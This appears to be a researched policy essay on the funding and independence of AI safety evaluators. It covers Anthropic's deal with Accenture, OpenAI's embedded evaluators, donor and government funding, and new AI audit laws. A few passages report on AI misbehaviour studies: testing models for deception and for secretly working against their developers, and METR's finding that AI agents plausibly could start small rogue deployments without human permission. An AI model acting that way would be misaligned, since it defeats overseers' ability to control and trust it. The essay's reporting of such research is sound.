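Anthropic bars evaluators from holding its shares and also wants them not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture easily meets the financial condition. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, and even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, spread evenly over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that revenue. It is harder to say whether Accenture is operationally independent, because it relies so heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code.

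### The open letter of the same day

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on the day of the Accenture announcement. The letter does not mention Accenture, but one of its conditions would rule the firm out. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they review. They did not define "significant", but an alliance involving 30,000 staff must surely count.

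The signatories objected to developers paying evaluators only when the pay depends on the findings, and nothing public suggests that Accenture's pay does. They also asked that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluator. Anthropic could have paid an evaluator directly under these conditions, provided that the two had no other important business together.

Several signatories lead organisations that could compete with Accenture for this kind of work. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, runs Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models and that founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. A rule against other commercial ties suits small nonprofits but would exclude many large consulting and accounting firms, which increasingly use or sell the models they would have to review. The rule may still be right, since Congress imposed something similar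 on company auditors after Enron, but it would leave fewer reviewers, at least until some firms decided that reviewing AI companies was worth more to them than selling those companies' products.

The letter's signatories also wanted companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, let them speak to the board without going through management, and not sue them over unwelcome conclusions. These protections would help an evaluator like Accenture.

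### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

Anthropic holds the first two of the five powers over a reviewer outright, because it supplies the money and chose the firm. It set the price together with Accenture. It has promised to give up most of its control over access by letting evaluators see roughly what an employee sees, so they would not have to ask for each document. The promise is hard to assess because, when Anthropic announced the deal, it said that many details were still undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

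The terms for renewal and publication are unclear. Anthropic announced in October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic does not appear to have made the same promise about Accenture. If Accenture reports only to Anthropic, its work may still make the models safer, but outsiders will not be able to rely on it to check Anthropic's claims.

### The case for paying Accenture

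Anthropic could at least start quickly, signing up Accenture within days of pledging to embed evaluators. By comparison, the leaders of Gujarat's regulator approved a new audit scheme in 2012, but it did not take effect until 2015. Anyone who thinks that AI models could become dangerous within a few years has reason to prefer a conflicted evaluator now to one with a better funding arrangement in 2030.

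The contract would also bring much more money into the field than it has had before. Anthropic's share alone, if spread evenly, would be $200 million a year, over twice the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Accenture can also hire and train people faster than a nonprofit. But a large budget may simply draw scarce specialists away from METR and the government institutes.

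Access may be the strongest argument for having the developer pay, since no fund or levy yet comes with the power to make a developer admit reviewers. Apollo Research (2026), in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, welcomed the companies' promises of access but warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little effect on actual decisions. A developer that pays for a review may be more inclined to use it, but may also feel entitled to influence its contents.

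Anthropic also deserves some credit for admitting that it would prefer the money to come from another source. Few bond issuers before 2008 said that someone else should pay the agencies rating their bonds. The admission helps readers discount a favourable report, but they still don't know by how much. It probably won't improve the evaluator's judgement either, since the advisers in the company-valuation experiments remained biased even when they knew about their bias.

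### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI had used outside testers before, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described them as a protection against blind spots. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models secretly work against their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses what goes on inside models).

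At least one of the four, Transluce, works without a fee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and a workspace, and must approve each member of the team. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. It has to ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce wrote that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

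| Power | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the money | Anthropic | OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but no fee |
| Chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Sets the price | The two companies; apparently not public | No price |
| Sets scope and access | Access comparable to an employee's, with details undecided in September | Selected models and records for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
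| Controls renewal and publication | Terms apparently not public | A larger assessment planned for early 2027, details not final; Transluce controls its report, within limits |

On paper, Transluce, which takes no money from OpenAI, has much narrower access than Accenture, which Anthropic pays. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Transluce has published its terms while Anthropic has mostly announced its intentions. But Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. It hopes to return in early 2027 for broader and deeper access, and a harsh report this winter could put that at risk.

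The limits on publication are the most disputed part of OpenAI's programme. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it finds that such a model deceives its users, the public will not learn this from the report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. This is a real safeguard because someone with authority over OpenAI would know about the problem, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to act.

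Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before publishing anything it learned from talking to employees, unless it can establish the information some other way.

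For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that embedding was supposed to provide. Apollo's right to report refusals is therefore valuable, because a report full of them would make OpenAI look bad.

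Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agreed that the promise was unmet but was glad the programme existed at all, because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

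Goodfire's position is the oddest of the four. Its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A possible buyer matters at least as much to a small company as a client does, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values remaining a separate company. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025.

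### AEF-1 and its gaps

Transluce plans to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, the Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations. The standard requires that the company under review have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers ties such as shareholdings and current jobs.

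These rules do not ban payment by developers, at least as the Forum's founder applies them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which it wrote to meet the standard, allows it to charge developers for evaluations if it discloses the payment. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. It also refuses money from anyone who wants editorial control and reports the share of its income that comes from AI companies and their employees. Accenture could probably meet the rule on control, since no single client controls a firm of its size. It would have to disclose its Claude business, but the Forum's letter of September 2026 would bar Accenture from the work altogether.

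Bak-Coleman published a detailed criticism of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. People involved in the project had pointed him to the standard after his first post on the Forum's ties to the AI industry. He noted that about a third of the standard's 39 references are to its authors' own work and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine.

His clearest example is the checklist's question about employment, which covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses pending job offers, and an evaluator who left the developer last month could answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. PNAS, for instance, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Adding one question about recent work and another about job negotiations would easily close the gap. OpenAI's programme already has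 rules on cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures.

AEF-1 bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar control by a competitor, which might gain from a damaging report. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose them when it reports on OpenAI, but the investment alone would not disqualify it. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. On the panels that write American heart disease guidelines, a member with a tie to a competing drug maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule.

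Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure could fix this too, if donors agreed to it. His complaint about future access is harder to answer, because disclosure would not help and only someone other than the developer could guarantee access.

None of this proves that a conflict has changed a finding. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, the most prominent result from any of these evaluators since the Accenture deal. A member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded that nobody on the team worked at the company. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from the report's disclosures, so METR had told its readers about them even though the checklist did not cover them.

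The report did little to help Anthropic. It described how the company was using AI to significantly speed up the development of new models, and NPR reported that it had led some people to call for new regulation. A team without the job talks might have been harsher, but nobody has shown that. Under METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the question is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders probably would in this case, and even more would if they read a favourable report on Claude from Accenture.

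## AI evaluators funded by donors and governments

METR and Transluce have evaluators working inside AI companies, but neither charges those companies a fee. Donors pay for most of their work, and taxpayers fund the testing done by the British and American governments. None of these evaluators risks losing a developer's fee after a harsh report. But they still need developers to give them access, and some of the donated money comes from people who work at AI companies.

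### Who pays METR, Transluce and AVERI

METR has the strictest funding rules of the main nonprofits. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns away donations made or directed by employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

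METR seems to have been less strict in the past. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's "conflicting incentives".

In the financial year ending in December 2025, employees of OpenAI supplied 6% of Transluce's revenue and employees of Anthropic supplied 32%, all from their own assets. The donations were unrestricted, so the donors could not tie the money to a particular project. Transluce received no revenue from the companies themselves.

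Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with millions of dollars in shares and donated a month later would not be counted in the 32%. The two figures are therefore a minimum for the money that depended on the two companies' success.

According to Brundage and colleagues, rules for auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Anthropic's employees are separate donors rather than a single client, and they may disagree about what Transluce should do. But many probably hold Anthropic shares, so a fall in the company's value would leave them all with less to give at the same time.

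The donations also complicate Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, because Anthropic is OpenAI's closest competitor. A critical report on OpenAI would please some of Transluce's donors because it would hurt a competitor. Transluce's policy requires it, when publishing findings about a system, to disclose any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. The policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

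AVERI, Miles Brundage's nonprofit, plans some pilot audits but does not want to become an audit firm. According to Fortune, by January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff over two years. The goal works out to about $460,000 per person per year, and an organisation that runs many tests might need more. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies a majority of the money. Five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had offered AVERI free credits for using their models. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview, puts the number of developers at six and adds that AVERI avoids taking cash from them.

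| | METR | Transluce | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from developers | None | None in 2025, but policy allows paid evaluations | None |
| Gifts from developers' current employees | Barred | 38% of revenue in 2025 | Accepted from non-executives |
| Free use of models | Yes, a significant amount | Allowed, with disclosure | Credits from five or six developers |

Free use of models is harder to classify than cash. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd for the developer to charge for that. But METR also uses its free tokens (the units developers use to bill for model use) for general research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise. If a developer withdrew the tokens, METR could still pay salaries, but its work could become slower or more expensive.

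### The argument that this independence is partly apparent

In a November 2026 post, Bak-Coleman examined where the evaluators' donors got their money. He mapped the ties between AI companies, the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

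Most of his examples are people. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani has ties to all three nonprofits in the table. He sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists him as a co-author affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company, a donor to AVERI.

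Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". He doubts that putting a nonprofit between the companies and the evaluators would reassure anyone. He anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but says he objects to the structure, whatever the individuals intend.

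The argument is strongest on independence in appearance. The test in METR's own policy is whether people would trust an assessment less, and many probably would after seeing Bak-Coleman's map. He makes an exception for a few members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and says the map is not exhaustive.

The map offers much less evidence about independence in fact. It counts a former job, a shared board member and a large grant all as connections, although they give people very different reasons to soften a report. A donor with $100 million in Anthropic shares could lose a great deal if a report led to strict regulation, while a researcher who left OpenAI years ago and sold her shares would lose nothing and may have left because she distrusted the company. Showing that the ties change findings would require comparing evaluators with different funding on the same model, as the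 researchers in Gujarat compared auditors with backchecks, and Bak-Coleman's post does not attempt this.

Some of the evaluators' defenders think the ties help. Brundage told Fortune that AVERI's donors from AI companies "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since employees who wanted to protect their company would have little reason to fund people who want it audited. But a donor might welcome general scrutiny of the industry and still dislike a report that damaged their own employer.

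AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). This explains the ties between evaluators and labs, but it doesn't make them harmless. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee of an AI company work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company under review.

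### Leaning towards developers and leaning towards alarm

By September 2026, as developers looked for outside reviewers that the public and the government would accept, some White House officials and AI executives were objecting that the existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies, Curi reported. Critics also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. They criticized a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident, who is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

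These objections concern opposite biases. A reviewer close to a developer might play down a flaw, while one who belongs to a movement worried about human extinction might exaggerate it. Bak-Coleman seems to suspect both, since he opens his post by complaining about "crank claims" that AI will destroy humanity and then argues that the evaluators are too close to the companies.

The two biases do not necessarily cancel out. A reviewer could exaggerate how powerful a model is while being too generous about how well the company controls it. Donors who worry about catastrophe would see their fears confirmed, and the developer would get a report describing an impressive, responsibly managed product. Overstating a model's capabilities does not always hurt its developer. Curi notes that some existing evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models' abilities.

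METR's published work does not consistently lean towards alarm. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and forecasters use its measurements of how quickly AI agents are improving to predict when AI will transform society. But its *Why donate?* also describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An organisation that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to publish that result or advertise it to donors.

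Donors may have more influence over which questions evaluators ask than over the answers. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using companies' non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. They want auditors to cover harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm as well. If most donors care about catastrophes, an evaluator can report honestly on everything it tests and still leave these other harms unexamined. A conflict-of-interest disclosure policy will not reveal the gap, because it applies only to studies that were carried out.

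Each bias also calls for a different remedy. Recusal and limits on shareholdings help when a reviewer has a reason to protect a developer, but they do little about a sincere belief that AI is dangerous, because a reviewer can hold that belief without any financial stake. For that bias, it helps more to publish methods, so that sceptics can repeat the tests, and to include people with different views of the risk. Experiments on expert witnesses and auditors suggest that neither kind of reviewer would notice their own bias.

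### Access dependence

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. As Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026, developers take part voluntarily and decide whom to invite, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model may feel some pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could end the invitations.

Access can also affect an evaluator's income indirectly. Donors support METR partly because it can see things that they cannot. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator that has never been paid by a developer expects $20 million in future donations and would lose half of them if developers stopped showing it unreleased models. A harsh report that raised the chance of exclusion by 10 percentage points would reduce its expected donations by $1 million.

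The best evidence that evaluators' dependence on developers for access affects their reports comes from METR itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

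METR then listed the ways in which its need for good relationships had affected the project:

- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about this only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and it contested few removals.
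- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR's account shows that depending on developers for access can influence an evaluator even if it takes no money from them, and that this influence may lead to omissions rather than false statements. However, leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

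Letting companies withdraw silently may be the most serious of these concessions. Each company received a private report before METR wrote the public one. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had ever taken part. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew. Before 2008, bond issuers could similarly hide an unwelcome rating by not publishing it.

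METR has also published findings that an evaluator worried about losing access might have withheld. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation, although Anthropic had only just given METR employee-like access. One report does not prove that METR has never withheld findings, but it makes it less likely that METR routinely does so. METR's prominence may also give it some protection, because a developer that shut it out would have to explain why.

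Less famous evaluators have less protection, since a start-up with five people could lose its access without any press coverage. Even leading organisations were small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Koivula and Tlaie argue that many assessors are so small that they easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

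### The case for government testers

Public money should help with some of these problems. A government tester does not need wealthy donors, and developers may hesitate to offend a state body. Stein and colleagues argued for public testing in 2024, when governments were deciding what their new AI institutes should do. In the nine American auditing regimes they studied, public bodies did more of the auditing where possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. They were also more involved where a few firms dominated the market.

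Advanced AI fits that description well. Stein and colleagues therefore wanted public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals. They estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety. They thought private firms could handle reviews of management and security, along with tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers.

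The supply of testers is small by that standard. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI across nonprofits and government institutes. By Stein's estimate, a single large jurisdiction could employ all of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded example. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and receives £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It tests leading models before release and works with developers on safety. It can also direct more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

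Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Both institutes have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In some of these collaborations, testers saw a model's reasoning or internal company documents, at a time when most private evaluators could only send the model questions. Being part of a government may therefore have helped the institutes get better access, though the nonprofits' embedded work has since narrowed the difference.

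The British institute has published findings that are probably unwelcome to the industry. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before, according to *AI Security Institute*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Developers often need to argue that their models do not give novices such help. However, the finding concerned AI systems in general, so it is a weaker test of the institute's independence than a damaging report on one named model would be. Brundage and colleagues considered the institute unusually open for a government tester but thought it still published a limited amount.

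Brundage and colleagues disagree with Stein's group about how much testing governments should do themselves. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, partly because of pay, and adapt too slowly to new kinds of model. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI, and would rather have private auditors do most of the testing under public supervision. Both groups want a mixture of public and private testing, and disagree mainly about who should run the most sensitive tests. The British institute shows that a government can hire capable people, but it is less clear that many governments could do so at once, when the same few hundred specialists also have offers from AI companies.

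### Budget cuts, political direction and voluntary access

A tax-funded tester depends on politicians for its budget. The AI Security Institute says it has long-term funding commitments, but a later government could revise them. The PCAOB's recent budgets show that politicians can restrict the funding of even a body with its own compulsory fee, which neither AI institute has.

Cutting the AI Security Institute's budget could also weaken METR, which the institute helps fund. A government that wanted to save money or avoid unwelcome findings could therefore weaken a public evaluator and a private one with a single decision. Evaluators with several kinds of funder are safer only if those funders would not all withdraw together.

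Politicians can influence a tester by changing its purpose, even if they leave its budget alone. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a new team on criminal misuse and closer links with the national security community. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* calls the change a "reset". A democratic government is entitled to set such priorities, and criminal misuse of AI is a real danger. But ministers can change the tester's list of risks when they want to, and a risk they remove may not be tested at all.

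Governments also want things from the companies they test. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help British government agencies improve public services. A government that hopes to buy a developer's model or attract its investment has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Accenture has a comparable conflict over its Claude business. Testers inside a government department are close to the people making those deals, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That dual role may help warnings reach the prime minister quickly, but it makes the institute look less separate from government policy.

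Governments recruit from the same small community as the nonprofits, so public employment does not remove the personal ties that Bak-Coleman criticises either. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Government testers can also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside access to frontier systems, including for tests by the British and American institutes, was still at the developers' discretion. Refusing a government tester would be riskier for a developer, since ministers could respond with a law or stop buying the company's products, but this threat depends on the government's willingness to act. In September 2026 the White House still preferred a voluntary framework, and one official told Curi that the leading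 companies needed to agree on what they wanted. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told her that companies' openness rested only on "their goodwill", which he did not think was enough.

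## AI audit laws and the proposals for pooled funds, levies and insurers

From 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require large AI developers that operate in the state to hire an independent auditor every year. No other American state has gone that far, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as it does under the other AI audit laws of 2026.

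### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. That rule would have stopped banks from paying a rating agency only when they liked the rating, but they could still have taken their next deal to another agency.

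The Act also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but its definitions do not cover the term. A shareholding surely counts, but a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic might not.

The Act gives auditors a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR and the government institutes have no such right. The developer may still require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no notes. It cannot withdraw access partway through an audit because the auditor has displeased it, but it can choose a different auditor the following year.

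The Act requires auditors to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mainly means publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. Developers write their own plans, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. The same part of the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A determined auditor could take this as a reason to test the developer's claims, but auditors don't have to run their own experiments.

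A developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, even if the findings are unfavorable. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets and security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A developer that fails to have an audit done can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Levi and colleagues. Companies of this size could easily afford the fine, so the embarrassment may deter them more. The Act creates no body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work.

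### What became of California's SB 813

California's main bill on AI reviewers, SB 813, became law in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state Senate accepted the final amendments by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also wrote, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, that it passed in September, but the Institute for Law & AI wrote that it had failed.

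The Institute's essay described an earlier version of the bill. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would originally have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions, then tried giving the work to a new state commission and dropped that as well. A milder bill with the same number passed without the legal shield.

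The final law tells California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), state-approved private bodies that check AI systems. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. No company has to hire one. If a developer is sued, the court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria for its own reviewers.

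From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will allow only registered auditors to audit whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. However, individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company while working on its audit, or audit work in which they had a significant part as its employee during the previous 12 months. Those two rules close the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final law does not. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

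AB 1405 creates an "AI Auditors Registration Fund", which collects auditors' registration fees and pays for running the register. It is not a pooled fund for paying auditors. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove it from the register. Unlike the PCAOB, however, the agency has no duty to inspect a sample of audits, so someone outside it would have to notice a lenient audit and report it.

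OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This committed it to little, since neither bill requires a developer to undergo review, but OpenAI also called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

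### Connecticut, Congress and the European Union

Connecticut's law, passed in May 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to prefer the IVO most likely to pass them. With at most five to choose from, an IVO that gains a reputation for strictness could soon run short of customers.

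In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Some protection is sensible, because a developer could use lawsuits to frighten a small reviewer. But protecting reviewers from lawsuits by the public also makes it less risky for them to hide a flaw, as it did for the credit rating agencies.

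The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers would typically select and pay their IVOs under schemes like Connecticut's and the FRONTIER AI Act. These schemes draw partly on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers pay them. Supporters of the idea argue that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that competition will keep private regulators' standards up to date. However, IVOs would compete for developers' business, as the credit rating agencies did for the banks'.

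The European Union's Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie note. Signatories are expected to find their own evaluators, and the code does not create a fund to pay those evaluators.

| Law or bill | Is review compulsory? | Who approves reviewers? | Who chooses and pays? |
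|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody, though auditors must be competent | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants a review |
| California AB 1405 | No | The same agency keeps a register | The audited company |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Typically the developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | Department of Commerce | Typically the developer |
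| EU Code of Practice | In some situations, for developers that sign | No licensing system yet | The developer |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend a payment model but called for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also wanted standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

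By December 2026, the alternatives to developer payment were more detailed than they had been a year earlier, but most of the progress had not been put into practice. Illinois had banned fees that depend on the result, and California had restricted auditors' job negotiations, but developers in both states could still choose their auditors. The largest new commitment of money, Anthropic's contract with Accenture, was a developer-pays arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues found in November that many of the bodies needed to run an independent system, including a fund administrator, did not yet exist or lacked the authority to do the job.

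### A fund that developers would set up themselves

Koivula and Tlaie modelled their proposal on Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars, medical devices and much else. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. AI developers may have less reason to pay for a good inspection than factory owners did. A factory owner whose boiler exploded could lose the factory, whereas most of the damage from an AI disaster could fall on people with no connection to the developer.

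The Frontier Model Forum would bring developers together and provide the fund's first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each developer would then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion would pay $9.5 million and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million, which gives the proposal's range of roughly $10 million to $50 million per leading company. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Philanthropists could also contribute.

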